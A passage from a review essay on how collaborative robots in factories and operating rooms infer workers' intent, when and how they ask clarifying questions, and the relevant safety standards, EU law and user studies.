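The researchers chose to subtract one time step from the Movers score for each pause. If 3.9 is the number of pauses per round, the coach's advantage would disappear with a penalty of more than about 4 time steps per pause. Participants responded positively to 77.8% of the statements about the coach in Movers and 57.8% in Flood. They were least satisfied with its timing in Flood, and one complained that a late suggestion had wasted a few moves.

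The trial doesn't show that the benefit came from pausing to compare plans. The coach could see the whole map, while the players could see little of it and had no other source of advice. Just showing them where the robot was heading might have worked as well. Seo and colleagues describe the pause as a chance for the team to reflect, but the coach displayed one recommended action and a "Confirm" button. Players could ignore the advice after clicking but couldn't tell the coach it was wrong.

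This does little harm in Movers, where any order of boxes works as long as both partners choose the same one. But a worker with a cracked seal needs to be able to object. The robot could stop and say, "I think the seal is sound, so I'm bringing the cover. What's your plan?" This reveals the robot's assumption and lets the worker correct it. It takes longer than asking "cover or new seal?", so the robot should save it for disagreements that the shorter question can't settle.

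### Three questions for the pump station

If the doubt is only about what the worker wants, a short question is enough. It should distinguish between the explanations that are still plausible, name the part or step, and allow a one-word answer. It should also allow "neither", in case the right explanation isn't on the robot's list. *Phrasing Questions* (Kruijff and Brenner, 2009) similarly recommends making clear what a question is about and what kind of answer the robot needs.

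Suppose the robot's belief is 50% for "cover", 40% for "new seal" and 10% for something else. It could ask any of these:

| Question | What a truthful answer tells the robot | Effect of an automatic "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| "Is something wrong?" | Whether there is a problem, but not which part to bring | The robot stops for no reason |
| "Do you want the cover?" | Whether to bring the cover, but not what to do after a "no" | The robot may bring the wrong part |
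| "Cover, new seal or neither?" | Which part to bring, or that it should bring neither | The robot can tell that this isn't an answer |

If the robot asks "Is something wrong?", the worker has to guess what information it needs. "Do you want the cover?" is easier to answer. But if the worker says no, the robot's best guess is a new seal, which is right only four times in five. Overall, the robot would do the right thing 90% of the time if it asked about the cover, compared with 50% if it didn't ask anything.

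The third question removes that remaining error as long as the worker answers truthfully. It is slightly longer, and it requires a next step if the worker answers "neither". The robot can then ask an open question such as "What do you need?", or keep its arm still until the worker asks for something.

None of the three explains why the robot is asking. According to *Phrasing Questions*, the wording should also reveal the beliefs and intentions behind the question. "You touched the seal. Cover, new seal or neither?" would do this and take about a second longer. The explanation is probably worth including for the first few days, while the worker is learning what triggers a question, but not after hundreds of pumps.

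### Choosing words that the listener will understand

A question can offer the right options and still confuse the worker. If the seals and covers are both black, "the black one?" describes a seal accurately but doesn't distinguish it from a cover.

Tellex, Knepper and colleagues (2014), in *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*, developed a way to avoid such wording. Their robots assembled IKEA tables and asked a person for help when something went wrong, for instance when a table leg was out of reach. The program took a model for understanding instructions and ran it in reverse, scoring each candidate sentence by how likely a listener was to understand it correctly:

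score = fit with the intended meaning / sum of the fits with all possible meanings

For example, "the black one" might have a fit of 0.9 with the seal and 0.9 with the cover, which gives a score of 0.9 / 1.8, or 50%. "The black ring" might have a fit of 0.8 with the seal and 0.1 with the cover, which gives 0.8 / 0.9, or 89%. A robot that looked only at the fit with the seal would choose "the black one". Dividing by the sum corrects this by lowering the score of phrases that fit something else equally well.

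Tellex and colleagues showed people online a picture of the scene and a request, and asked them which of five videos showed the action the robot was requesting. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| How the robot chose its words | Correct responses |
|---|---|
| Always "Help me" | 21.0% |
| Fixed template, such as "Please hand me part 2" | 47.0% |
| Best fit with the intended action | 52.3% |
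| Best chance that the listener understands | 64.3% |
| Written by a person | 94.0% |

Modelling the listener helped, but the robot still did far worse than a human writer. One reason was its tiny vocabulary. Many people confused the leg "near" the table with the leg "under" it, and the robot had no phrase such as "next to" to clarify the difference. Current language models could supply many more candidate sentences, but a program would still need to check whether each one could refer to the wrong part.

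In a test with real robots, 16 people worked on an assembly task of their own and helped when the robots asked. Eight heard "Please help me", and the other eight heard specific requests. The share of responses without errors was 77.6% with specific requests, compared with 57.1% with "Please help me". Response times and the share of problems solved were also better with specific requests, but not significantly. The experimenters had to step in 39 times because of software faults or possible damage to the robots, so the test is better evidence about the wording than about the system as a whole.

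Some participants answered a robot's request with a question, which the robots couldn't handle. A robot at the pump station should at least be able to respond when the worker asks "which seal?"

### Finding the gap in the robot's model of the worker

The answer "new seal" settles what to do with this pump, but not whether the worker rejects every nicked seal or just disliked this one. The robot may therefore have to ask again when it encounters another nicked seal.

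*Model Elicitation through Direct Questioning* (Grover, Smith and Kambhampati, 2020) describes how a robot can ask about such rules. The robot lists the conditions and effects that the person may or may not attach to each action. For each one, it constructs a situation where everything else the action needs is in place, then asks whether the person could reach a certain goal from there. If the person says no, the one remaining condition must be the reason.

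In their example, a person who used to operate one robot now works with a new one. The new robot can topple while turning unless its arm is tucked in and its torso is lowered, but the old one had no such requirements. To find out whether the person knows about the arm, the robot describes itself in room A with its torso lowered and its arm out, and asks whether it can move to room B. A "yes" shows that the person doesn't know the arm has to be tucked in. If the person might answer "yes" because they would tuck in the arm first, the robot names the exact plan and asks whether it would work.

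At the pump station, the robot could ask, "If a seal is in place and has only a nick on its outer edge, can the cover go on?" This isolates one rule, and the answer applies to every later pump. It takes longer to think about than "cover or new seal?", so it suits a break better than the moment when the worker has a hand in the housing.

In simulated planning problems, the program needed an average of 3.7 questions to settle 4 unknown conditions and 9.3 or 9.4 to settle 10. Ten independent conditions allow 1,024 different models, so distinguishing them all with yes-or-no questions would take at least ten questions. The program needed slightly fewer because it sometimes asked for a whole plan, which gives more information than a yes-or-no answer. Preparing the questions took about 2 to 30 seconds, but the robot could do this in advance.

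No people took part in the study. The method makes the strong assumptions that the person's model is on the robot's list and that the person always finds the best plan. It aims only to learn what the person believes. Grover and colleagues point out that the correct model may differ from the person's, so the robot may still have to work out who is mistaken after it gets an answer.

### Interruption and workload

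Listening takes attention, even when the speech is well worded. Tabrez and colleagues cite research in which interruptions led to more errors in skill-based tasks. A busy person may also get no benefit from the speech, as with the player who missed Sawyer's warning even though it came with an explanation.

Liu, Shrutika and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptive Communication Support on LLM-powered Human-Robot Collaboration*, varied how much a robot talked. Sixteen people played a cooking game with four versions of a robot controlled by a language model. One never spoke, one replied only when the person spoke first, one suggested a strategy about every 20 seconds, and one gave instructions for every subtask. Each person played one 60-second trial with each version in an easy, a medium and a hard kitchen, for a total of 192 trials.

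In the easy kitchen, pairs scored highest with the robot that only replied, averaging 83.6 points compared with 53.6 across all four robots. In the medium kitchen, the robot that instructed constantly did better than the one that only replied. In the hard kitchen, suggestions every 20 seconds worked better than constant instructions. Liu and colleagues think people spent too much effort interpreting and answering poor advice, but they inferred this from comments and did not measure workload directly. The robots used GPT-4o, and a newer model would probably give better advice in the hard kitchen.

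These results apply only loosely to clarification requests, because the robots mostly gave advice. The game also paused during strategy discussions, so the scores leave out some of the time spent talking.

People didn't always prefer the robot that helped them most. Ratings of trust and intelligence rose as the robots talked more. But in the easy kitchen, more than half the participants preferred the silent robot, even though they scored lowest with it. A factory that asks workers only whether they trust a robot could therefore miss that they want it to be quieter.

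### Trust in what the robot says

*Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) compared different things a robot might say when it disagrees with a person. In an online task, 151 people helped a robot called HERB carry a table through a door. The robot needed to face the door so its sensors could detect the exit, but the instructions nudged people towards turning the table the other way.

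| What HERB could say | People who switched to the robot's plan |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% |
| A command, such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | 100% |

Only the command made people significantly more likely to switch than silence did. Trust ratings were equivalent for the silent robot and the one that gave commands. The study did not show this equivalence for the robot that said "I think I know the best way", and several participants doubted that statement. In a follow-up with 52 people, HERB said "I know the best way" instead. This time 90% switched, up from 79%, but the increase was not significant, and trust was about the same.

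Sawyer's reasons persuaded people and HERB's did not, probably because Sawyer named a rule that the player could check against the board, while HERB only claimed to know better. Nikolaidis and colleagues cite a driving study in which people preferred hearing "There is an obstacle ahead" to hearing only that the car was braking, and drove better with it. At the pump station, "the gauge shows no crack" is likely to work better than "I know this seal is fine".

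Everyone in the experiment followed the robot's command, and the robot did have the better plan. Workers might be equally willing to follow a robot that is wrong, although participants were clicking a button online rather than lifting a table. Commands are therefore safest when the robot has strong evidence and a mistake is easy to undo.

### Habitual and wrong answers

When the usual answer is "yes", people may start giving it without thinking. Neither the RARE study nor the Socratic trial measured this, although clicking "Confirm" to get back to a game could easily become automatic. In an invented example, a worker reaches towards the seal on 200 pumps, wanting the cover on 106 of them and a new seal on the other 94. Each time, the robot asks, "Do you want the cover?" If the worker automatically says "yes" on half the pumps that need a new seal, the robot hears "yes" 153 times. If it acts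 on every "yes", it will bring the wrong part 47 times.

By asking "Cover, new seal or neither?", the robot can detect a worker who says "yes" automatically, but not one who says "cover" automatically. Asking less often on ordinary pumps should help, because the answers to the remaining questions are less predictable. The robot can also compare answers with what happens next. If the worker often says "cover" and then refuses it, the robot should give less weight to the worker's answers.

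The wording of a question can also cause wrong answers. Mississippi State University's *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track* describes an experiment in which 100 people watched a slide show of a theft and then answered questions about it. When a human interviewer's questions mentioned objects that had not been there, people's recall became 40% less accurate. The article presents robot interviewers as a way around the problem, so people may be less suggestible when a robot asks. The participants were also recalling a past event, whereas a worker can look at the seal again. It still seems wise for the robot to ask "Is the seal damaged?" rather than "Where is the crack?", which assumes there is one.

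A robot that admits doubt may also get better answers. *Ask The Right Question* (Goodwin, 2012) summarizes two experiments by Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey in which people with limited time could help a robot or ignore it. They answered more carefully when the robot expressed uncertainty, although they didn't seem to notice the uncertainty. The robot also had to put its questions in context to get correct answers. "I can't see the seal clearly. Is it damaged?" expresses uncertainty and gives context, and it lets the worker know that the camera may be at fault.

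## Collaborative robots in manufacturing

On a production line, the written work instruction is an unusually good source for a robot's task model. It fixes the steps and their order, and engineers lay out the bench to match. A robot that follows the same instruction can predict most of what a worker will do before the worker moves.

### What a work instruction does for the robot

Suppose a worker has to fit four connectors. If the worker can fit them in any order, there are 24 possible sequences, and each connector has a 25% chance of being first. An instruction that fixes the order raises one connector's chance of being first to nearly 100%. It also makes departures from that order easier to detect, because a reach for the third connector is surprising only if the robot expected the first.

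Product variants weaken this advantage. If the line builds two pumps with different covers, the robot can't determine from the steps alone which cover to bring. The production order specifies the cover, so scanning a barcode on the housing is better than inferring the answer or asking for it.

Rework is harder for the robot to handle. A pump that has failed its leak test comes back with the cover on, and the worker takes it apart in roughly the reverse order of assembly. Almost every movement is then improbable under the normal task model, so the robot needs a separate model for rework, and the worker needs a simple way to select it, such as a button.

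Workers also develop shortcuts. Someone might seat five seals in a row and then fit five covers, to reach less often. Production databases don't record such habits, so the robot has to learn them from the worker.

Evidence from real production lines is mostly about how workers feel. *User Experience of a Smart Factory Robot* (2016) reports interviews about a robot that tightens screws on motor blocks. The worker positions the block and screws, then checks the robot's work and corrects it if necessary. According to the paper's subtitle, assembly line workers "demand adaptive robots". The paper also cites a questionnaire study of robots without fences. Workers' experience of these robots was rather negative at first and improved over time, but never became as positive as their experience of fenced robots, which they did not have to collaborate with. These findings do not show how often a robot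 did the wrong thing.

*Human-Cobot collaboration's impact on success, time completion, errors, workload, gestures and acceptability* (Fournier, Jeoffrion and colleagues, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment in which 120 people did a simple and a complex assembly task, half with a human partner and half with a cobot. The pairs with a cobot were more likely to succeed, and task complexity had less effect on their workload and output quality, but they took longer and needed more gestures.

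### Failing to detect a person and misreading one

When a robot arm moves towards a worker who doesn't expect it, the cameras may have missed the worker's hand because a housing hid it. Alternatively, the robot may have located the hand accurately but wrongly inferred that the worker wanted a part.

When a robot hits a worker's hand, it may have failed to detect the hand or misread the worker's intent. Better sensors or a larger safety distance can fix a detection failure, but fixing misread intent requires a better model of the worker or a robot that asks the worker. A record of the collision alone doesn't distinguish these causes, so investigators also need a log of where the robot located the hand and what it inferred the worker wanted.

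### How hierarchical intention tracking works

*Hierarchical Intention Tracking for Robust Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Assembly Tasks* (Huang, Mun and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that tracks two levels of intent at once. Foxconn Interconnect Technology, a connector manufacturer, supported the work. The same group extended the method in *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025).

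In both studies, a person and a robot arm assemble four pairs of waterproof wire connectors. The person aligns each pair by hand, in any order, and the arm pushes the two halves together. The push sometimes fails, partly because the researchers added a random error to the arm's position. They assumed the robot couldn't reliably detect a failed push, so the person has to notice it, take hold of the arm and guide it to the right spot.

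The upper level of intent is the mode of collaboration: either the person is working separately and the arm should keep clear, or the person wants to guide the arm. The lower level is where the person's hand is going, which can be one of the four assembly regions, the area with the loose parts, or the robot's gripper. The 2025 program updates its belief 30 times a second:

1. It keeps 99% of the probability of each intention and spreads the other 1% over the alternatives, since people change what they are doing.
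2. For each target, it predicts where the person's right wrist would go if it were heading there at its recent speed, and compares this with what the cameras recorded.
3. It pools the evidence for the separate targets to update its belief about the mode.
4. It uses the belief about the mode to work out the final probability of each target. If there is a 70% chance that the person is working separately, and a 60% chance that they are heading for region 2 if so, region 2 gets 42%.

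The first step keeps the robot from getting stuck on an old conclusion. With five possible targets (the four regions and the parts area), even one that the robot had ruled out gets a probability of 0.25% before each update. If every camera frame then favours that target two to one over the others, its probability passes 80% after ten frames, or a third of a second.

A high probability isn't enough to make the robot act, because the hand may only be passing. The program also requires it to last:

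| What the robot concludes | Condition | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| The person is aligning a part | One region stays above 80% for 2 s | Waits until it drops below 25%, then pushes the part |
| The person wants to guide the arm | This mode stays above 90% for 0.5 s | Stops avoiding the wrist and moves towards it |
| The person doesn't want the arm after all | The hand is heading elsewhere, with a probability above 80% for 1 s | Goes back to its own work |
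| The person has taken hold | The contact force exceeds 20 newtons | Follows the person's hand |
| The person has let go | The force stays below 3 newtons for 1.5 s | Pushes at that position |

The 2025 version added the check in the third row. While the arm approaches, the program switches to a second set of hypotheses, about whether the hand is still moving towards the gripper. Without this check, a person who doesn't want the arm has to fend it off.

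### What the user studies found

The 2022 study was a pilot with five people, who each did ten trials with each system. An average of 1.2 of the four pairs remained unassembled when the robot could only work separately, and none did with intention tracking. People spent 5.7 joules of effort per trial with intention tracking, compared with 21.0 when they had to move the arm by hand throughout.

In 2025, ten people did six trials with each of four systems. The researchers excluded 4 of the 240 trials because the participants had not followed the procedure.

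| System | Time | Person's effort | Pairs not assembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot works separately | 103 s | not applicable | 1.84 |
| Person guides the arm throughout | 64 s | 31.8 J | 0 |
| Intention tracking, no self-correction | 171 s | 13.4 J | 0 |
| Intention tracking with self-correction | 167 s | 8.9 J | 0 |

Intention tracking with self-correction reduced effort by 72% compared with guiding the arm throughout, but took 2.6 times as long, partly because the arm moved at 30% of its maximum speed for safety. In 2022, Huang and colleagues expected a better system for adjusting speed to distance to close the gap, but the 2025 robot still ran at 30%. At these speeds, a factory would probably choose the method only if hand guidance strained its workers.

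The benefit of self-correction is less clear. Over all trials, the average times of 167 and 171 seconds are too close to tell apart. In trials where the robot wrongly approached the person at least once, self-correction cut the average time from 202 to 178 seconds and the effort from 20.5 to 9.3 joules. Self-correction ought to help in these trials, but there were only 54, from ten people.

The study also counted misreadings. The self-correcting robot made at least one unwanted approach in 33 of its 57 trials. It averaged 0.86 unwanted approaches and 1.74 real recoveries per trial, so about a third of its approaches were unwanted. In some cases the person's hand was passing the gripper on its way elsewhere, and in others the person had reached for the arm and then changed their mind. More accurate tracking of the wrist would not have prevented the second kind of error.

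Participants rated how well the robot understood whether they wanted to guide it at 4.7 out of 5 with self-correction and 3.7 without. They gave the highest safety rating, 4.3, to the arm that moved only when they moved it. The self-correcting robot scored 3.7 for safety, but the study did not report a significant difference between the two.

The robot checks its guess by approaching the person instead of asking a question. The person confirms the guess by taking hold or corrects it by moving their hand away. This works in noise and with gloves on, and it shows the robot exactly where to push, which would be hard to describe in words. The drawback is that the robot has to move towards someone to find out that they don't want it to.

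Guiding the arm also resolves only one kind of mismatch. Like Fang and colleagues' drone, the robot tracks where someone is going but not what they do there. If a worker at the pump station spent a few seconds prising out a cracked seal, the robot would press the cover on as soon as the worker's hand left. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's list of intentions is fixed in advance and propose letting the list grow.

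### Assembly systems that use messages

*Bidirectional Communication Control for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ferrari, Benzi and Secchi, 2022) describes a robot that negotiates with a worker by voice. When the worker requests a task, the robot first simulates it. If something is in the way, the robot checks whether relaxing one of its limits, such as the minimum distance from an obstacle, would help. If so, it proposes this alternative through an Alexa speaker, and the worker accepts or refuses.

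Twelve members of the laboratory used this system and a version with one-way communication, in random order. The average time was 96 seconds with the two-way system and 115 seconds with the one-way version, a statistically significant difference. But when the one-way robot stopped without completing a task, the researchers added a penalty of 1.5 times the task's average duration, to represent the time a worker would lose finding out what was wrong. This estimate is reasonable, but it means that part of the 19-second advantage comes from an assumption.

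The system also deals with a different problem from the one at the pump station, because it shows what the robot can't do when the worker's intent is already clear from the request. A factory should restrict which limits the robot may offer to relax. The robot may offer to move closer to a box, but not to reduce its safe distance from a person.

*Human Robot Collaborative Assembly Planning* (Rizwan, Patoglu and Erdem, 2020) describes a Baxter robot that assembles a coffee table with a person and can ask about the person's intent. If the robot observes the person holding a table leg, it can ask whether they want to attach it. It can also offer help, ask for help, or request that the person attach a part or put it down. Rules block inappropriate messages. For example, the robot doesn't ask for help from someone whose hands are full, or ask anyone to handle a part with a sharp nail.

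The planner prepares every message in advance, along with a response to every possible answer. This took between 7 and 106 minutes for the 15 test problems. Rizwan and colleagues estimate that replanning during the work would take about 3 minutes even in a simple case, which they consider too long for a conversation. Like Shekhar and colleagues' planner, this one suits only a job that stays the same, because it prepares everything beforehand.

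It can also produce many messages. In the test problem with the most dangerous parts, the longest path through the plan had 42 steps, 21 of them messages. At 4 seconds each, the messages would take 84 seconds. When the robot could reach most of the parts itself, the longest path had 25 steps and only 5 messages. Rizwan and colleagues demonstrated the system with volunteers but did not measure whether the questions helped them. Every part had a printed marker, which the volunteers had to keep in the camera's view.

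More recent systems use large pretrained models. *Replanning Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision-Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual-Correction* (2026) presents a robot that turns an ambiguous spoken or written command into a specific action, such as selecting a tool or a place to grip. *Learning to Assist* (2026) tests a robot on a problem much like "cover or new seal". As a person assembles a miniature chair, the robot has to recognise whether they are about to attach the seat or the back, because the two need different bolts and a different screwdriver. The word "implicit" in the paper's subtitle suggests that the robot works from the person's actions rather than a request. The tasks take place on a tabletop, and published tests of such systems on production lines are hard to find.

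### Noise, gloves and cycle time

Factory noise makes a robot more likely to mishear a worker's answer, so the robot should ask a spoken question only when it has more doubt about the worker's intent than it would need in a quiet setting. Hearing protection has a similar effect, because the robot may have to repeat the question, which takes longer.

Gloves can make a touchscreen unreliable and hide the finger positions that a camera needs to recognise hand signs. Large buttons avoid both problems. The robot could light up the tray of seals and the tray of covers, and the worker could press the button beside the tray they want, or a third button for "neither".

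Cycle time changes the calculation in a less obvious way. Suppose the line allows 60 seconds per pump and the work normally takes 58. The worker then has 2 spare seconds, so a 4-second question delays the line by 2 seconds and a 20-second mistake delays it by 18. Dividing one by the other gives the new threshold:

threshold = (4 − spare time) / (20 − spare time)

| Spare time per pump | Ask when the chance of being wrong exceeds |
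|---|---|
| 0 s | 20% |
| 2 s | 11% |
| 3 s | 6% |
| 4 s | 0% |

With 4 spare seconds, a question doesn't delay the line, but a mistake still delays it by 16 seconds. A little slack therefore favours asking, even when the schedule is tight. The formula counts only delays to the line, not the effect of interruptions on the worker, so a robot probably shouldn't ask every time it has a slight doubt.

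### What the robot does while it waits

While the pump robot waits for an answer, it can finish a movement that is useful either way, such as returning to a point midway between the trays. If it is holding a part, it should keep holding it out of the worker's way. When the next step is hard to undo, the robot shouldn't treat silence as a "yes", so after a few seconds it should repeat the question or leave the step to the worker.

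Waiting for an answer is different from a protective stop, in which a safety function halts the arm because a person is in danger or a safeguard has tripped. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), part 1 of ISO 10218, has separate clauses for emergency, protective and normal stops, and another for monitored standstill, in which the motors can stay on while a safety function checks that the robot isn't moving. Monitored standstill would suit a robot waiting for an answer next to a worker.

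If the robot used protective stops to wait for answers, workers would see dozens of them a day and might stop treating them as warnings. Relying on predictions of a worker's intent to trigger safety stops would be more dangerous. In the trial that Huang and colleagues illustrate, their 2025 program identified the person's target correctly in 90% of camera frames. At 30 frames a second, it was wrong in an average of three frames every second. That is accurate enough to choose a part, but not to decide whether an arm stops before it hits someone.

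A sensible rule is that an intent estimate may make the robot more cautious but never less. The robot may slow down when the worker seems about to reach across, but it must still keep a safe distance even if the worker seems to want a handover. Hierarchical intention tracking breaks this rule when the arm stops avoiding the worker's wrist and approaches it. A production version would therefore need limits on speed and force that make contact harmless even when the estimate is wrong.

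The standard's clauses on collaborative applications cover hand-guided control, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limits. These all concern the robot's motion and its contact with people, and none of the clause headings is about the person's intent. According to ANSI, the American standards body, the 2025 edition clarifies the functional safety requirements and adds cybersecurity requirements.

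### What machinery law requires

The EU's new Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Some older guides give 14 January, but the consultancy IBF Solutions lists that date as corrected, and a Northern Ireland Assembly document confirms 20 January.

The change affects how manufacturers show that a robot complies. A machine that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal counts as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers. BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of ISO 10218 part 2, has an annex linking its clauses to the old Directive. Manufacturers who plan to rely on it after January 2027 should check that the EU has also listed it under the new Regulation.

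EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act into the Machinery Regulation. This should save manufacturers from having to do two separate assessments. The European Commission still has to write the detailed requirements, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, manufacturers may use standards adopted under the AI Act.

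These requirements cover AI that is a safety component of a machine, or is itself a machine covered by the Regulation. A program that decides whether the arm may approach a person's hand is probably a safety component, while one that only chooses between a cover and a seal probably is not. Keeping the intent estimate out of the safety functions is therefore likely to make a robot easier to certify as well as safer.

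### Monitoring the worker

A robot that infers intent has to watch people closely. A camera that records a wrist position 30 times a second collects 864,000 positions in an eight-hour shift. To learn one worker's habits, the robot must keep some of this data, which can also show how fast that person works and how often they hesitate. Ferrari and colleagues' voice assistant also sends recordings of the worker's speech to servers outside the factory.

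The AI Act's definition of emotion recognition covers AI systems that infer people's "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, which the Act defines broadly enough to include behavioural characteristics. Read literally, this could include a robot that uses gaze to infer that a worker wants a seal. However, the Act's preamble gives examples such as anger, shame and amusement, which are unlike a worker's wish for a part. The preamble also excludes the mere detection of obvious gestures and movements, unless the system uses them to infer emotions.

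The Act's ban at work is narrower than the definition. It prohibits AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and doesn't mention intentions. A robot that tracks a hand to predict the next part is therefore probably outside the ban. But a robot that asks fewer questions when a worker's face or voice suggests annoyance would be inferring an emotion, and avoiding irritation is not a safety reason. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the safety exception is narrow and doesn't allow general monitoring of stress at work. The robot's designers could get much the same result by having it count how often the worker ignores a question.

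Some uses of intent data could bring a robot under the Act's high-risk rules even if they have nothing to do with emotion. Those rules cover AI intended to evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, or to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour. A robot that learns who is slow with covers and takes over that step might count as allocating tasks in this way. To reduce the risk, a factory could delete the camera data after each pump, keep only the few probabilities the robot needs, and bar managers from using those probabilities to assess anyone.

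### What factories use today

Little of this has reached factories, where most robots and people still do their tasks independently or in sequence. The screw-tightening robot is typical, since the only information it needs is that the screws are in place. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) reviews a few commercial robots that work closely with people, and argues that they would be much better collaborators with robust language abilities. Its tests with ChatGPT are simple proofs of concept.

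In most industrial settings, humanoid robots must still slow sharply or stop when someone comes too close, according to Entrepreneur's *Nvidia Is Tackling a Hidden Problem in Humanoid Robots*, which draws on a Bloomberg report. This makes it awkward or impossible to pass tools back and forth or adjust a part while the robot holds it. Nvidia proposes software that gives robots a clearer sense of their surroundings. That should help them detect people, but even a robot that detects a worker perfectly may misjudge which part the worker wants.

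Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most of them also concentrated on physical safety, and that safety standards lag behind the technology. Until a robot can legally and safely come close enough to hand over a part, manufacturers have little reason to pay for software that predicts which part the worker wants.

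## Robots in surgery and care

Surgical robots work closer to people than factory robots do, since their instruments are inside the patient. The plan for an operation is also looser than a factory's work instruction. Much of it is unwritten, and the surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses don't always have the same plan in mind.

### How far surgical teams share a plan

*Assessing the similarity of mental models of operating room team members* (Nakarada-Kordic, Weller and colleagues, 2016) measured how closely team members agreed on the order of tasks in an operation and on who was responsible for each. It studied 20 teams from two Auckland hospitals, each with two surgeons, two anaesthesia staff and two nurses. Before each of two simulated abdominal operations, each member separately put 20 task cards in order and marked which of the three groups was responsible for each task. Average agreement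 was 87% on the order and 70% on responsibility.

These percentages are on different scales. The researchers scored agreement on order by dividing the gap between two people's positions for a card by 19, the largest possible gap, and subtracting the result from 1. Two people who shuffled the cards at random would score about 65%. For responsibility, random choices among three groups would agree a third of the time. The teams therefore got about 63% of the way from chance to perfect agreement on order, and 55% on responsibility.

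Agreement on some tasks was barely better than chance. It was under 40% on who should check the patient's position on the table, a task all three groups tended to claim. Most surgeons wanted to inform the intensive care unit at the start of the stab-wound operation, while most nurses and anaesthesia staff wanted to do so in the second half. A robot whose task model came only from surgeons would predict an early call and treat the nurses' later timing as an inconsistency.

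The study measured agreement before the teams had talked, and a briefing might settle many of these differences. It didn't test whether disagreement led to errors. But some differences do harm patients, as in the protamine case that motivated the AI Coach. A pause to compare plans, like the one in Socratic, is least disruptive before the first incision.

### Communication failures in the robotic operating room

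In robotic surgery, the surgeon usually sits at a console 2 to 5 metres from the patient, according to *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a 2026 review. The surgeon loses eye contact with the team and sees few of their gestures, so they have to communicate more through speech. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery*, a 2023 review, found that the most common communication problem was having to repeat something.

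*Speech communication interference in the robotic operating room* (Sutkin, Steele and Brommelsiek, 2024) reports observations of 78 robotic operations over 215 hours. The researchers counted 687 disruptions to talk about the surgery, or 3.2 an hour. About a fifth, or 1.7 per operation, came at a critical moment. Almost 95% delayed the operation, and some led to near misses. Surgeons coped by leaning out of the console to repeat themselves or by sending a message through someone else.

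Loud equipment caused 10.8% of the events and overlapping conversations caused 4.2%, while 66.1% happened because people were busy with another task. Headsets and better speech recognition would help with noise, but a talking robot's questions would give a busy team one more thing to attend to.

*Miscommunication associated with flow disruptions in the robotic operating room* (Simonson, Corpin and Steele, 2025) studied 75 operations and found that people more often failed to respond when machines were loud or conversations overlapped. Silence in an operating room may therefore mean only that nobody heard, so a robot that took silence as agreement, as Leonardo did, would be dangerous there.

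Poor communication is also associated with worse results. *Quality of Communication in Robotic Surgery and Surgical Outcomes* covers 40 robotic operations from 2013. Each standard deviation decrease in staff-rated communication quality was associated with 51 millilitres more blood loss and 31 more minutes of surgery. The analysis adjusted for the patient's weight and earlier abdominal operations, among other things, but a difficult operation could still have caused both the bleeding and the poor communication.

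### What surgical robots do by themselves

Most surgical robots have no task model that could conflict with the surgeon's intent. The da Vinci system, the dominant robot in chest surgery, copies the surgeon's movements at the console. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a January 2026 review, puts 86% of the surgical robots cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration at level 1 of 5, where the surgeon keeps complete control. Another 6% are at level 3, where the robot carries out a task such as suturing while the surgeon supervises.

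The five-level scale comes from *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024). That paper reviewed robots cleared between 2015 and 2023, so the percentages may not account for newer robots. *The robotic PIANO*, a review from October 2026, also relies on clearances from those years. It adds that experimental robots have joined sections of bowel under supervision in controlled conditions.

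A more autonomous robot doesn't always need to understand intent. *Surgery 4.0*, from August 2026, places laser eye surgery and robotic bone milling at level 4 on a slightly different autonomy scale. In both, the surgeon approves the plan and the machine then carries it out as a programmed sequence. The surgeon's intent is fixed before the machine starts, so the machine doesn't have to infer it.

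*An eye-tracking based robotic scrub nurse* describes a 2021 proof of concept for a robot that acts on requests during an operation, delivering instruments in response to the surgeon's gaze. The surgeon talked less to the human scrub nurse about the task when the robot was there. That saves effort, but a glance at a screen doesn't tell everyone else in the room what comes next, as asking aloud for scissors would.

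### Detecting ambiguity from the words alone

Spoken requests keep the team informed, but the robot has to interpret them. Davila, Colan and Hasegawa built a program that checks whether an instruction is clear before a robot acts on it (*LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots*, 2025). They labelled "Adjust the position slightly and proceed" as ambiguous, and an instruction to set the endoscope, the camera inside the body, to 30 degrees downward as clear.

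The program works in four steps:

1. Five raters, all based on the same language model but with different prompts, score the instruction from 0 (clear) to 10 (very ambiguous). One reasons step by step. The others look for unclear wording, missing context, missing details of the procedure, and ambiguities that could cause harm.
2. The program measures how unusual the scores would be for an ambiguous instruction, and then for a clear one: unusualness = |mean score − average for that class| + 0.5 × variance of the scores.
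3. It uses conformal prediction to compare each result with instructions that people have already labelled. If fewer than about 10% of the labelled ambiguous instructions were as unusual as this one, it rules out "ambiguous", and it does the same for "clear".
4. If only one label survives, it gives that label. If both or neither survive, the instruction is "uncertain". A robot would ask about anything ambiguous or uncertain, and another language model suggests what the surgeon should specify.

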